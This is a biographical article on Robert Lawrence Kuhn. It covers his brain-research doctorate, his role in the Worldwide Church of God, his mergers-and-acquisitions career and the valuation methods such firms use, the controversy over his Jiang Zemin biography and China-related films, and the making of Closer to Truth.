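# Robert Lawrence Kuhn: brain scientist, investment banker, writer on China and host of Closer to Truth

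## From brain research to investment banking

Robert Lawrence Kuhn (born 1944) is an American investment banker, author and television host. He earned a doctorate in brain research and became rich arranging the sale of companies. He also wrote a biography of the Chinese leader Jiang Zemin and created *Closer to Truth*, a public television series on science and philosophy, which he funded with the money he made in banking.

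### Brain research at UCLA

Kuhn received a BA in human biology from Johns Hopkins University in 1964, at nineteen, and a PhD in anatomy and brain research from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 1968. His biographical notes, including *robert lawrence kuhn* on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, list the degrees in much the same words. Journalists' accounts differ slightly. Schiavenza (2020), in *Inside Man*, a long profile for the business magazine The Wire China, says Kuhn studied medicine at Johns Hopkins. Christianity Today's *First of Two Parts* (1977) reported that the university's medical school admitted him at eighteen and that he had his doctorate at twenty-two, a year too young for a 1968 degree.

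Kuhn (2024) writes in *A Landscape of Consciousness*, an essay for the Foundational Questions Institute, which funds research in physics and cosmology, that his doctoral subject was thalamocortical evoked potentials. The thalamus is a structure deep in the brain that relays nearly all sensory signals, except smell, to the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. An evoked potential is the small change in voltage that follows a stimulus such as a click, a flash or a shock to a nerve. A single response is too faint to see against the brain's other electrical activity, so researchers repeat the stimulus many times and average the recordings. Activity unrelated to the stimulus tends to cancel out, leaving the response. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so a hundred repetitions cut it to a tenth. A physiologist can use the timing and shape of the averaged wave to work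 out when a signal reaches the cortex and how the thalamus and cortex act on each other.

Kuhn's doctoral work dealt with the physiology of sensation and did not amount to a theory of consciousness, a subject he took up on television from 2000 and surveyed in a long journal article in 2024. He seems to have published little of the doctoral work. In the journal article, *A landscape of consciousness*, Kuhn (2024) gives his credentials as the thesis topic, the UCLA Department of Anatomy and Brain Research Institute, and the years 1964 to 1968, but mentions no publication from his research there. Schiavenza credits him with an "influential paper" that distinguished human from animal brains, but gives no title, journal or date. The most likely candidate dates from the next decade and comes from outside science.

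### The church years

Kuhn left brain research for a church, but his short official biographies skip the twelve years between his UCLA doctorate and his management degree in 1980. Schiavenza's profile skips them too, which gives the impression that he left research for banking.

The best evidence is the 1977 report in Christianity Today, an evangelical magazine. Its writer had published a book on the Worldwide Church of God, an American denomination that Herbert W. Armstrong founded in 1934. Members kept a Saturday sabbath, paid tithes and expected the end of the age within their lifetimes. Church leaders objected to parts of the book but invited the writer to their headquarters in Pasadena, California, in the spring of 1976. He stayed nine days and talked at length with Kuhn. His account of Kuhn's position there is therefore independent and first-hand, although the details of Kuhn's earlier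 scientific career probably came from Kuhn himself.

By that account Kuhn graduated in 1969 from Ambassador College, the church's college, and in 1971 became administrative assistant to Garner Ted Armstrong, the founder's son and the voice of the church's broadcasts. The church had about 66,000 baptised members and took in $66.8 million in 1975. Christianity Today described Kuhn and Stanley Rader, the church's lawyer and financial chief, as joint coordinators of the whole operation. Kuhn handled ideas, doctrine and culture.

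The two men also conceived and ran the Ambassador International Cultural Foundation, which put on 64 concerts in its 1975–76 season with performers such as Vladimir Horowitz, Maria Callas and Yehudi Menuhin. The foundation paid for the concerts, and ticket buyers chose a charity or one of the foundation's own benevolent projects to receive their money. It hired Robert Shnayerson, a former editor-in-chief of *Harper's*, to edit a glossy magazine, *Quest/77*, which Kuhn regarded as the first of a series on the human spirit. Shlomo Cunin, a Los Angeles rabbi, accused the foundation of secretly aiming to convert Jews, but Reform and Conservative Jewish groups supported it. Herbert Armstrong told church members that the foundation was a way of getting their message to heads of government.

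Kuhn's other task was to revise what the church taught. Christianity Today's *Second of Two Parts* lists 29 changes of doctrine and practice that Kuhn outlined to the reporter. Kuhn prompted one of them himself in 1969, when he suggested to Armstrong that a verse in Isaiah did not support a claim Armstrong had based on it, that a hundred years would separate two of the resurrections at the end of time. Armstrong dropped the claim. Kuhn also coordinated the Systematic Theology Project, an attempt to write an official handbook of the church's beliefs. At its launch in May 1976, ministers received a 33-page outline and new statements on seven topics, including divorce, healing and race. Each statement was marked as replacing everything the church had previously published on the subject.

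The missing paper may belong to this period. In the post *Closer to the Truth* (2020), Herbert Armstrong's Tangled Web of Corrupt Leaders, a blog critical of the church, traces Kuhn's first prominence to a 1972 article in the church's free monthly magazine, *The Plain Truth*, titled "Why the Vast Difference between Animal Brain and Human Mind?" Another post on the blog, *Robert Lawrence Kuhn*, adds that he wrote often for this and two other church periodicals. The article's subject matches Schiavenza's description, and its date fits too, since Schiavenza seems to place the paper before Kuhn turned thirty. But a blog is weak evidence, and the match remains a guess. If it is right, "influential paper" is a generous description of an article in a religious magazine, although the magazine was very widely read, with circulation peaking at 3.8 million in 1975.

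The question in the article's title was under discussion in the church. Armstrong had once taught that human nature was essentially the same as that of animals, but he later decided that people have a "spirit" that gives them creativity and a moral sense. He did not consider this spirit an immortal soul. Christianity Today compared it to a blueprint or tape recording of the person, which God stores after death until the resurrection. The idea resembles virtual immortality, the survival of a person through a copy of the mind in a computer, which Kuhn explored decades later as a philosophical question.

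Kuhn's position in the church collapsed in 1978. That June, Herbert Armstrong expelled his son from the church, and EBSCO's *Evangelist Herbert W. Armstrong Excommunicates His Own Son* lists a theological project that challenged the founder's doctrines among the causes. Kuhn had assisted the son and coordinated such a project. The same blog reports that Armstrong later banned the Systematic Theology Project and that Kuhn cut his ties with the church in 1978. No better source confirms the break, but it fits the sequence of events.

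Two years later, in 1980, Kuhn received a master's degree in management from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as a Sloan Fellow. The Sloan Fellows programme was a full-time year for mid-career managers, so it accounts for one of the two years. It is unclear what Kuhn did in the other.

### Into finance

When asked why he went into investment banking, Kuhn said "because that's where the money was", a line that newspapers had long attributed to the bank robber Willie Sutton. Schiavenza reports this as a joke, and it is not a full explanation. Money may well have been why Kuhn chose finance, but he had chosen to leave science long before. At thirty-five, with a twelve-year-old doctorate and no recent research, he had no easy way back into neuroscience. He did have years of experience running a large organisation, which is what a mid-career management course looks for.

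During the 1980s Kuhn specialised in mergers and acquisitions, and wrote and edited books on management in his spare time. An author's note at the bookseller krainaksiazek.pl lists him as a senior research fellow at the IC² Institute of the University of Texas at Austin and says that he taught psychology and corporate strategy at several universities. The institute studies how new technology becomes a commercial business. Its founder, the businessman George Kozmetsky, was Kuhn's mentor and took him to China for the first time in January 1989.

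Kuhn's biggest finance book is *The Library of Investment Banking*, a seven-volume reference set for practitioners that Dow Jones-Irwin published in 1990, just as the takeover boom of the 1980s was ending. *Kuhn, Robert Lawrence 1944-*, an entry on encyclopedia.com, lists volumes on risk management, corporate and municipal securities, international finance, and mergers and leveraged buyouts (purchases of companies mostly with borrowed money). Another covers securitisation, in which a bank pools mortgages or other loans and sells investors a claim on the payments. The last volume is an index.

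Kuhn's management books have a narrower subject, creativity in companies. The same entry highlights *Creativity and Strategy in Mid-sized Firms* and *The Creativity Infusion*, which, according to its subtitle, is about how managers can start and sustain creativity. The premise is that new ideas depend partly on management, so an executive can set out to produce them, as with sales or quality, without waiting for a gifted employee. Groupthink, the tendency of a group to agree too soon, is an obvious obstacle. Kuhn later wrote an article for *Chief Executive* magazine that distinguished three types of groupthink and advised company heads on how to resist each.

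### How a private company changes hands

In 1991 Kuhn became president and part-owner of The Geneva Companies, a California firm that arranged the sale of privately owned mid-sized businesses. Its typical client would be a person or family who had built up a manufacturer or distributor over decades and wanted to retire. Unlike a listed company, such a business has no daily market price, and its owner has usually never sold a company before. Owners pay a firm like Geneva to value the business, look for buyers and help with the bargaining.

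To value a private company, the adviser must first correct its accounts, because owners often run personal costs through the business or pay themselves more than a hired manager would earn. Suppose a company reports $2.6 million a year in earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA), and its owner draws $400,000 more than a replacement would cost. Adding back that excess gives adjusted EBITDA of $3 million. If similar companies have recently sold for six times adjusted EBITDA, the company's estimated value is $18 million.

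A second method starts from the cash that the company will generate. If next year's cash flow after tax and investment is C, if it then grows at a rate g for ever, and if buyers want a return of r on so risky a purchase, the value is

V = C / (r − g)

With C at $1.8 million, r at 15 per cent and g at 5 per cent, V is again $18 million. Such figures are fragile. If buyers demand 17 per cent instead of 15, the value falls to $15 million, although nothing in the company has changed. Advisers therefore spend much of their effort making the business look less risky, for example by showing that it does not depend on one customer or on the owner's personal contacts.

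The search for a buyer has to be discreet, because staff, customers and competitors may react badly to news of a sale. The adviser first sends out a short description that doesn't name the company. Interested buyers sign a confidentiality agreement and receive a full memorandum. Some are companies in the same trade, which can pay more if they expect to cut duplicate costs or gain customers. Others are investment funds that plan to resell the business in a few years. The adviser tries to keep several bidders competing until one signs a letter of intent, usually in return for a period of exclusive negotiation. That buyer's accountants and lawyers then examine the books and contracts, and the buyer uses any problems they find to argue for a lower price. Part of the payment may also depend on later profits, so the amount the owner receives can differ considerably from the headline price.

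Advisers earn most of their income when the sale closes, as a percentage of the price. Under a traditional scale, the Lehman formula, they receive 5 per cent of the first million dollars, 4 per cent of the second, 3 per cent of the third, 2 per cent of the fourth and 1 per cent of the rest. The fee on an $18 million sale is therefore $280,000. Advisers to smaller companies often charge double, and many also ask for a fee in advance, which covers the valuation and gives them some income if no sale follows.

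This way of paying is known to reward advisers for closing quickly and moving on to the next client rather than holding out for a higher price. If an adviser holds out for months and raises the price from $18 million to $20 million, the owner gains almost $2 million and the adviser $20,000. Owners can protect themselves with a percentage that rises once the price passes a target. After leaving investment banking, Kuhn gave company heads ten principles for not overpaying their investment bankers in a piece in *Chief Executive*, according to a summary in MBA Depot's *Robert Lawrence Kuhn*, an index of articles for managers.

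### Geneva and Citigroup

According to Kuhn's biography at the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with technological risks, he was president and co-owner of Geneva from 1991 to 2001, when it was the largest mergers and acquisitions firm in the country. Encyclopedia.pub has the same claim in nearly the same words, so both texts probably go back to one biography, most likely Kuhn's own. Encyclopedia.pub adds that the firm represented middle-market companies. Wall Street banks such as Goldman Sachs handled single mergers worth tens of billions of dollars in those years, so Geneva can have been the largest only by number of clients or deals, and only among firms that served middle-market sellers. Within those limits the claim is plausible, but neither text gives figures to support it.

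It is also unclear how much of the firm Kuhn owned. He was its president but evidently had a senior partner, since Schiavenza mentions a "boss" at Geneva who could not understand why Kuhn spent his free time giving seminars in China when he could have been playing golf or touring Italy.

The sale of the firm is better documented. Schiavenza writes that Citigroup, the New York banking group, acquired Geneva in 2000 for a reported $200 million, and links to a Los Angeles Times story of September 14 that year announcing the purchase at that price. Citigroup may have wanted the business as a source of investment clients, since an adviser to retiring owners knows months ahead who is about to have several million dollars to invest. Citigroup also owned Smith Barney, a brokerage that managed money for wealthy people. Kuhn moved to that side of the group. American Scientist's *Robert Lawrence Kuhn*,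 a contributor's note, lists him as managing director at Smith Barney/Citigroup, with an office in Irvine, California.

His share of the $200 million is not public. According to Schiavenza, it was enough that he never had to work again, and he put some of it into The Kuhn Foundation, the charity through which he launched *Closer to Truth* that year.

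## Advising, writing about and filming China

Kuhn was 44 when Kozmetsky took him to China in January 1989. He told Schiavenza that at the time he knew less about the country than the average person and was less interested in it. They went for a conference on commercial uses for Chinese scientific research, hosted by the State Science and Technology Commission, the government body in charge of science policy. Kuhn has also said that the invitation came from the commission's director, Song Jian, whom he regards as another mentor. China Vitae, a database of Chinese officials, describes Song as a Moscow-trained engineer and mathematician who was known for work on control theory and also belonged to the State Council, China's cabinet.

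For Kuhn, the best part of the trip was escaping the meetings to play table tennis against a member of the national team. He had persuaded his government interpreter, 23-year-old Adam Zhu, to sneak him out. Five months later the Chinese government crushed the protests in Tiananmen Square, and Kuhn assumed he was finished with China.

In 1990, at a conference he had organised at UCLA, Kuhn decided to return to China. He and others had confronted one of his guests, the senior Chinese official Kong Deyong, about Tiananmen. By Kuhn's account, Kong agreed that China had gone backwards but said this was more Kuhn's fault than his. Kong argued that thousands of foreigners like Kuhn had stayed away, which strengthened the conservatives and isolated the reformers. Kuhn recalls telling him he was right and promising to return. He then travelled to China several times a year for conferences and seminars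 on mergers and acquisitions.

Zhu became Kuhn's partner in this work. He had joined the Tiananmen protests, though he now calls his part in them naive. He then fled to the United States and earned an MBA, and Kuhn hired him as a junior analyst at The Geneva Companies. Zhu has worked with him ever since as interpreter, aide and co-producer. Kuhn speaks little Mandarin, so much of what he learns in China comes through Zhu or another interpreter.

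### The biography of Jiang Zemin

Kuhn made his first film about China, *In Search of China*, in 2000, but he became well known there through his 2005 book *The Man Who Changed China*. It is a biography of Jiang Zemin, who led the Communist Party from 1989 to 2002. According to Publishers Weekly, the book tries to counter the Western view of Jiang as a dictator. It presents him as a patriotic student protester who became a good-natured technocrat without great political ambition. Kuhn argues that Jiang changed China by staying in power after Tiananmen and nudging the country back towards economic reform.

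Kuhn had never written a biography. He employed teams of researchers to go through documents on Jiang's youth and early career, and he interviewed Jiang's sister, colleagues and political mentors. How far Jiang took part is unclear. In the Los Angeles Times' *Leader's Biography a Hit in China*, Kuhn said he had not asked for an interview because he knew Jiang would refuse. Yet Jiang speaks in the book's conclusion, in what looks like an interview, and Schiavenza reports that Kuhn eventually secured his cooperation. Kuhn also describes a dinner with Jiang's inner circle in Zhongnanhai, the leaders' compound in Beijing, where he told Jiang that Americans blamed him for the North Korean nuclear problem. Schiavenza gives no date for the dinner, so it may have taken place after the interviews for the book.

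The Chinese edition came out in Shanghai in February 2005 and was the first biography of a living leader from a mainland publisher. Kuhn got a promise that the translators would not change a word, but he let them delete passages. Censors removed about a tenth of the roughly 700-page book. By Kuhn's account, the cuts included 14 pages on the Tiananmen massacre, about a fifth of the deleted text, and he considered that cut acceptable. The omission is awkward in a biography of Jiang, who was party chief in Shanghai until the crisis of 1989 brought him to power. The publisher added a note warning readers that some of Kuhn's views, as a Westerner, differed from its own.

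The book reportedly sold about 600,000 copies in its first month or so, and later counts passed a million. Kuhn's biographies call it China's best-selling book of 2005. Provincial leaders received him on his tour, and state newspapers printed long extracts. The sales may reflect official approval more than popularity. Zhou Xiaozheng, a sociologist in Beijing, suspected that party officials were buying many of the copies, since ordinary readers preferred banned books.

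Western critics were mostly hostile. Mirsky wrote in *Towing the Party Line* that the party's propaganda department could have produced the book, although he thought Kuhn probably believed every misleading word of it. John Walsh, who taught at Shinawatra University in Thailand, found the first part "close to hagiography" because Kuhn had relied on people who admired Jiang, but he considered the whole book a valuable contribution that gave some insight into Chinese politics.

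### The dispute over who controlled the book

Bruce Gilley, a political scientist who had written his own book on Jiang, made a more serious charge in *Foreign Affairs* in autumn 2005. He wrote that from 2001 "a secret state propaganda team oversaw the writing of the book". He thought that China was the main intended market and that the biography was best read as an authorised self-portrait. Gilley wrote that Jiang chose Kuhn to tell his story, as Mao Zedong had chosen the American journalist Edgar Snow.

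Kuhn replied in the same magazine in 2006: "Jiang didn't choose me; I chose Jiang." He said that the idea and the money were his own and that he had made every editorial decision, though translators, researchers and editors had helped him. As proof of his independence, he cited his account of the 1999 American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade, which differed markedly from the Chinese media's version.

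The most detailed evidence comes from Ye Yonglie, a Chinese author of about 300 books, many of them political biographies. Ye told the Los Angeles Times that the government recruited him in 2001 to work with Kuhn on what his contacts called "Project 001". His main contact was a senior official at the State Council Information Office, which handles propaganda aimed at foreigners. Officials sent him a first-class air ticket to Beijing and introduced him to Kuhn and the idea of the book. Ye supplied an outline, a list of about 100 people to interview and 15 pages of events in Jiang's life. He expected to do the main interviews, write the first draft and share the byline, and was insulted to learn that he would be credited only as key researcher and interviewer. He dropped the matter after hearing that the project had been cancelled, and was surprised when the book appeared.

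Ye had a grievance, so his account needs some caution, but Kuhn confirmed part of it. He said that he had offered to hire Ye as a researcher, though never as a co-author, and that very little of Ye's material reached the final version. He agreed to thank Ye in later printings. Guo Weimin, a director general at the Information Office, said that the book was Kuhn's personal project and that "we only helped him make some contacts". Kuhn, however, said that the officials who helped him did so in a personal capacity.

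It is therefore fairly clear that a propaganda office helped set up the research. Kuhn may still have thought of the book himself, as he claims, because a plan already existed when Ye became involved, and Ye could not know who had first proposed it. Kuhn's claim to have paid for it is also plausible, because he was rich by then, although someone in the government seems to have bought Ye's air ticket. Editorial control is harder to judge. Neither Ye's story nor Guo's describes officials writing or approving Kuhn's English text, as Gilley's word "oversaw" suggests they did. Gilley gives the same starting year as Ye, but he may have taken it from Ye's story, which was published months earlier, so he should not count as a second witness.

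A separate review suggests that the book could have turned out much the same without any supervision. In *The Man Who Changed China*, published in the academic journal *The China Quarterly*, Gilley (2005) pointed out that many of the people Kuhn interviewed owed their careers or welfare to Jiang and seemed eager to return the favor. He thought even a determined biographer would have struggled with such sources, and he did not mention a propaganda team. Victor Shih, a China specialist then at Northwestern University, told the Los Angeles Times that Kuhn could not have reached these people without high-level help, which came in exchange for a positive book.

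Gilley also found material in the book that a propagandist might have left out. In 1957, at a car factory in Changchun, Jiang took part in persecuting two "rightists", one for being religious and the other for remarking that an American lathe was quieter than a Russian one. Jiang's wife recalled the files on his desk as a daily list of explosions, riots, murders and corruption. Gilley complained that Kuhn did little with such material and gave most of the book to official meetings and speeches. Kuhn also described a 2004 amendment as China's first legal guarantee of human rights, although nearly every Chinese constitution since 1954 had contained one. Even so, Gilley concluded that readers were better off with the book than without it.

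### Access, business and television

The biography brought Kuhn into contact with a new generation of politicians, including Xi Jinping, whom he met in 2006 when Xi was party secretary of Zhejiang province. Kuhn recalls that Xi took the book, turned straight to a photograph of three women and pointed out his wife, a well-known singer. Kuhn says he has met Xi three more times since, and has met eight members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top body, over the years.

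He drew on this access for *How China's Leaders Think* (2009), which he revised in 2011 to cover the leaders about to take power. He argues that the party's need to create jobs and provide social services commits it to long-term cooperation with its trading partners. The reviewer for The Washington Times (2010) accepted the point about jobs and services but thought Kuhn too ready to agree with the people he quoted. One official had told Kuhn that George W. Bush's wish to export freedom was as dangerously dogmatic as Mao's obsession with socialist purity. The reviewer replied with an old Cold War argument that a dictatorship which brutalises its own people will treat foreigners worse.

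Kuhn and Zhu then worked with Shanghai Media Group, a state-owned broadcaster, to produce *China's Challenges*, a documentary series directed by Peter Getzels. Chinese and American stations broadcast it. According to the China biography on Kuhn's website, the series won first prize in the China News Awards in 2013 and 2018 and a Los Angeles Area Emmy in 2016. Schiavenza confirms the Emmy and describes the films as presenting a problem China is facing, followed by the government's solution.

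Kuhn also presents *Closer to China with R.L. Kuhn*, a weekly series of interviews with Chinese officials and thinkers for CGTN (China Global Television Network), the state's international broadcaster. He says that the government began paying him regularly for this work in 2015 and had previously given him money only once, for travel in 1990. In 2011 he told the state newspaper China Daily that he advised the Chinese government but it had never paid him, and that his income came from foreign companies doing business in China. Ross (2020) quoted that denial in *PBS Stations That Received Millions in Federal Funds* without mentioning the later payments, which Schiavenza reported four months afterwards.

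The denial was consistent with Kuhn's account of his pay, but he had other financial ties to the state. Schiavenza traced several through company records. From 1999 Kuhn invested alongside state bodies, including in a joint venture with People's Daily, the party's newspaper, to publish a magazine called *Global People*. He put money into a Beijing technology company whose other backers included the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which Song Jian once headed. He also helped found Pacvia Communications, a Los Angeles company that made series for Chinese state television, and says he sold his share in 2005. Kuhn says none of these deals made him much money.

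His consulting business probably depended on official goodwill more than the investments did. Saudi Aramco, Daimler and the data-storage company EMC used his firm for help in China, and he arranged a meeting with Chinese officials for Robert Iger, then head of Disney. Such clients pay for introductions and for a sense of what leaders are thinking. Without access to officials, Kuhn would have had little to sell them, so he had a reason to stay on good terms with Beijing whether or not the government paid him.

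In December 2018, at a ceremony for the fortieth anniversary of China's economic reforms, Xi presented Kuhn with the China Reform Friendship Medal. Kuhn and the insurance executive Maurice Greenberg were the only Americans among the ten foreigners who received it. Xi crossed the room to thank Kuhn in person. The medal is good evidence that the leadership rated his work highly.

### The poverty film and PBS

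Kuhn's best-known film on China is *Voices from the Frontline: China's War on Poverty*, which PBS, the American public television network, withdrew. It is about Xi's campaign to end extreme poverty by 2020, in which officials identified poor households one by one and chose a remedy for each. By the government's count, the number of rural poor fell from 98.99 million in 2012 to 5.51 million at the end of 2019. The crew spent two years filming in six provinces and regions, including Xinjiang. They followed, among others, a young party secretary in a remote village, a Kazakh herder who took up raising camels, and old people whom the government had moved out of the mountains of Guizhou.

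CGTN's *入深山，出国门* (2020), a bilingual press release, describes one of the film's uncomfortable scenes, in which inspectors arrive unannounced at a poor household and hear that the official assigned to help has never visited. The local officials present turn red and have no answer. The scene supports Kuhn's claim that his films show China's problems, but it also makes the national policy look better, because the failure is local and the central government's inspection system catches it.

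PBS SoCal, the network's member station for Southern California, first showed the film in 2019. The station announced a new premiere for 11 May 2020 in *China's Race to Eradicate All Extreme Poverty by 2020* (2020) and called the film its co-production. Three days after the broadcast, the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news organisation, published Ross's report. Ross objected that the film did not disclose CGTN's links to the Chinese government or Kuhn's own ties to Chinese officials. CGTN had registered as a foreign agent in the United States in 2019 because of its government links. Ross also found that The Kuhn Foundation had given the station $70,000 between 2015 and 2018.

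Kuhn answered that the credits disclosed CGTN's role. He was right, and Ross himself quoted the line, which names The Kuhn Foundation and PBS SoCal "in association with CGTN". But a viewer who had never heard of CGTN would not learn from that line that a government was involved. Ross also repeated the charge about a secret propaganda team and wrongly credited it to the New York Times instead of Gilley in *Foreign Affairs*.

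According to CGTN, the State Council's office for poverty alleviation presented the film in association with CGTN, the foundation and the station. Ross did not mention the office, and the credit line Ross quoted leaves it out. The office ran the campaign, and the film includes an interview with the office's director. It is unclear what the office contributed, but its involvement is a more direct conflict of interest than CGTN's because the film was about the office's own work.

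PBS raised its concerns with the station on 20 May and removed the film from its streaming services. Conservative Daily News (2020), which reprinted a later Daily Caller report, quotes the station's chief executive, Andrew Russell, as saying that the concern was "around the funding and the funding relationship" and that PBS had found no other problem with the film's editorial integrity. The two Los Angeles stations that had scheduled the film stopped showing it while they reviewed it, but PBS let other stations show it. Kuhn called the withdrawal a shame and blamed "extraneous internal political matters in the United States". Politics did play a part, since the same film had attracted little notice in 2019, before the pandemic, but the question about funding was fair in both years.

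The argument went on for years. CODEPINK, an American anti-war group, protested outside PBS headquarters and accused the network of censorship. China Daily (2024) also described a censorship controversy and credited PBS with the production, although the American co-producers were a local station and Kuhn's foundation.

### Kuhn's critics and his answers

Schiavenza put the wider criticism to Kuhn later in 2020. James McGregor, an American author and businessman with long experience of China, called him a chronicler of the regime and "an apparently uncritical one". McGregor thought this had some use because it shows outsiders what the regime thinks of itself. David Shambaugh, a China scholar at George Washington University, was harsher. He said it was "selective pandering" for a foreigner to choose poverty as a subject after Xi had declared it important, and that Kuhn would not get his access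 for a topic the government did not want to publicise.

Kuhn replied that he tries to set China's problems in the context of its development and to explain how its leaders think about them. Some of his commentary goes beyond explanation. In February 2020 he blamed misguided local officials for the spread of Covid-19 and praised the national system, writing that history might thank China for its response. When Beijing announced a national security law for Hong Kong that year, he told CGTN's audience that the central government would defer to the territory as far as possible, as long as nobody crossed three "red lines", including any move towards independence.

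He also compared working for CGTN with selling any other product in China. He accepted that he might have a higher duty to say what he believed than someone selling phones, and said that he met it because he believed everything he said on air, though "it just may not be the totality of what I believe". With this frank answer he conceded much of McGregor's point, because viewers have no way of knowing what he has left out.

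Shanghai Media Group asked for cuts to a third season of *China's Challenges*, but Kuhn refused to make them and the season stalled. He called this an "extreme disappointment". Fifteen years earlier he had accepted the loss of the Tiananmen pages, but those cuts applied only to the Chinese translation. The third season was for PBS, so American viewers might have seen the censored version.

Schiavenza asked how Kuhn reconciled his disgust at Tiananmen with his response to Xinjiang, where the authorities had detained more than a million Muslims. Kuhn said that in 1989 he had made only one trip to China and had nothing to give up. He said that after all he had since done there, Xinjiang was not enough to make him reconsider the whole relationship. He left others to decide whether this made him morally weak. Kong had persuaded him to return in 1990 for the sake of Chinese reformers, but Kuhn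 was now talking about what he himself would lose by leaving.

### Commentary since 2022

Jiang died in November 2022. Kuhn wrote in the South China Morning Post that history would be kind to him. The biography briefly became a best-seller in China again, according to Closer To Truth's *Meet the Team*, Kuhn's current official profile. A few weeks earlier, Kuhn had written an essay for The Wire China on Xi's new leadership team. Both pieces are among the latest items on the opening page of *China Media*, the list of appearances on Kuhn's website. That page has nothing from 2025 or 2026, but the list may be out of date, so this doesn't prove that he has stopped commenting.

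His official biography from 2026 suggests that China now takes up less of his time. It refers to the foundation's China documentaries in the past tense, names *Closer to Truth* as the foundation's main project and leaves out the CGTN programme. But it still describes him as an adviser to China's leaders for more than 35 years and lists a book, *Xi Jinping's New-Era China: The Inside Story*, as forthcoming.

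## Making Closer to Truth

Kuhn was working on *Closer to Truth* years before Citigroup bought The Geneva Companies, although Schiavenza says the money from that sale allowed him to create the series. Kuhn gives his fullest account of its origin in a podcast interview, Beauty at Work's *Yearning for Understanding with Dr. Robert Lawrence Kuhn (Part 1 of 2)*. He says he had the idea in the 1980s. He wanted to look at points where someone had rationally challenged an accepted belief, even if the challenge later proved wrong. A small New York station was interested, but his father's clothing business ran into trouble, and then he had to turn Geneva round. He put the programme off until retirement, but in the mid-1990s he realised he would never retire.

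His first attempt was *MindQuest: Challenging Current Belief*, recorded in 1996. No station broadcast it, according to Closer To Truth, whose online archive has seven videos of it, each about an hour long.

Kuhn credits Mel Rogers of KOCE, then a small public station in Orange County, California, with giving him another chance. He filmed 28 half-hour programmes in 1999, and stations began showing them on 8 May 2000, four months before the Los Angeles Times reported the Citigroup deal. The May date comes from *Here's how Robert Kuhn is bringing America closer to truth*, which Brian Knowles wrote for the launch. Knowles was an associate producer of the series and a former managing editor of Worldwide Church of God publications, so he was not neutral, but he had no reason to get the date wrong.

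The sale therefore can't have paid for the first programmes, which Kuhn's earnings at Geneva probably funded, though it may well have paid for later ones. Schiavenza calls The Kuhn Foundation "newly-formed" in 2000. The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) announced a partnership with the series while Kuhn was still president of Geneva, and described the foundation as its funder and operator.

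The mixture of subjects goes back to Kuhn's teens. At fourteen or fifteen he could not choose between astronomy, physics and philosophy, and he settled on the brain because people know everything else through it. The programme's most persistent question, why there is something rather than nothing, dates from when he was twelve. Away at summer camp, he frightened himself with the thought that there might have been nothing at all, and then managed to forget what had scared him. He thinks the memory came back when he read "Why anything? Why this?", an essay by the philosopher Derek Parfit in the London Review of Books. The essay came out in 1998, two years after *MindQuest*, so it can't have started the project.

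### From studio panels to filmed journeys

In the first series, Kuhn spoke with several guests from different fields at once. He wrote to people he admired without expecting replies, but Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, accepted within ten minutes. Minsky's support made the programme credible to others, even though he had little respect for the philosophy of religion. *What is Conciousness?*, a listing from the City University of New York's channel, CUNY TV, describes a panel of two physicists (James Trefil and Fred Alan Wolf), two philosophers (David Chalmers and John Searle) and an anthropologist (Marilyn Schlitz). With five guests and less than half an hour, each could speak for about five minutes, but they could answer one another on the spot.

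Kuhn made 15 more studio programmes in 2003. In *Closer to Truth*, an article for readers of *Skeptic* magazine, Shermer credits the documentary maker Linda Feferman as producer and Bruce Murray, a Caltech planetary scientist, as co-producer. Neither Shermer nor the earlier accounts by Knowles and Caltech mention Peter Getzels, whom the programme now credits as co-creator. Kuhn met Getzels only in 2006, and told Beauty at Work that the two of them then developed "sort of a new Closer to Truth". He calls Getzels co-creator of the current series. The credit therefore refers to the later, filmed format, and Kuhn alone created the original programme.

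Getzels studied anthropology at Bowdoin College and the London School of Economics, did fieldwork in the Peruvian Andes, and then trained at Britain's National Film and Television School. According to IMDb's *Peter Getzels*, he worked as a staff producer in the BBC's science department and made a four-part series on ancient Egypt for National Geographic. He was used to filming people where they lived and worked, and *Closer to Truth* began to film professors the same way. Kuhn continued to write and host, while Getzels produced and directed.

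Kuhn and Getzels planned their first week of filming around a visit by the physicist Steven Weinberg. Weinberg, a Nobel laureate, had not taken part in 1999 and would not make a special trip for a television show, but he was already going to be in Southern California in the summer of 2006. They also flew in the philosopher John Leslie. Over about eighteen months, they interviewed people across the United States and in Oxford and Cambridge, and produced nearly 2,000 segments of seven to ten minutes, each on one idea. The first episodes aired in June 2008.

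In the new format Kuhn travels to laboratories, libraries and gardens and talks to one person at a time. Guests have longer to develop an argument, and nobody interrupts them. But they no longer meet each other, so if a philosopher makes a weak argument that a physicist could have exposed, only Kuhn is there to object. He also decides afterwards which answers to set side by side, which gives him much more control over the argument than he had in the studio. A single day's conversation can supply short videos for the website and material for several episodes.

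### One episode on consciousness

*Can Brain Alone Explain Consciousness?*, the seventh episode of the sixteenth season, returns to two guests from the studio years, Searle and Chalmers. It first aired on 17 January 2017, according to CUNY TV's *Can Brain Alone Explain Consciousness?* (2017). Kuhn opens by asking whether physical facts about the brain can account for mental experience and whether the philosophy of mind has made progress. Most episodes have four to six guests, but this one follows just these two over fifteen years, probably starting with the panel they shared in 1999.

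The choice suits the first question because the two men accept much of the same science but disagree about what it explains. Searle held that the brain causes consciousness much as the stomach causes digestion. He also thought that experience exists only for the person having it, so a description of nerve cells from outside will always leave something out. Searle saw no reason in this to look beyond biology, but Chalmers does. He argues that even if scientists explain how the brain discriminates colours, stores memories and controls speech, they will still have to explain why any of this comes with experience. He asks people to imagine a creature physically identical to a human being but with no inner life. If such a creature is even logically possible, he argues, the physical facts alone don't determine whether anyone is conscious, and nature must contain further basic laws that connect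 those facts to consciousness.

They differ over how much can be learned from imagining such a creature. Chalmers agrees that it could not exist under the actual laws of nature, but maintains that its mere possibility shows that consciousness is something extra. Searle thought that we could not learn what brains do in this world by imagining one with different laws. An experiment could not easily decide between them, since both expect a normal working human brain to be conscious.

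This is why Kuhn's second question, about progress, is the harder one. Fifteen years of brain research could pass without forcing either philosopher to change his mind. A viewer can still learn whether their arguments have improved and exactly where the two men disagree.

Kuhn's narration connects the interviews in a filmed episode. He speaks in the first person, as someone troubled by the question, and between interviews he says what has persuaded him and what has not. At the end he sums up the positions and usually leaves the question open, closing with the series title. The journey he presents is a little artificial, since he filmed many of the interviews long before he wrote the narration, but it helps viewers follow an abstract argument.

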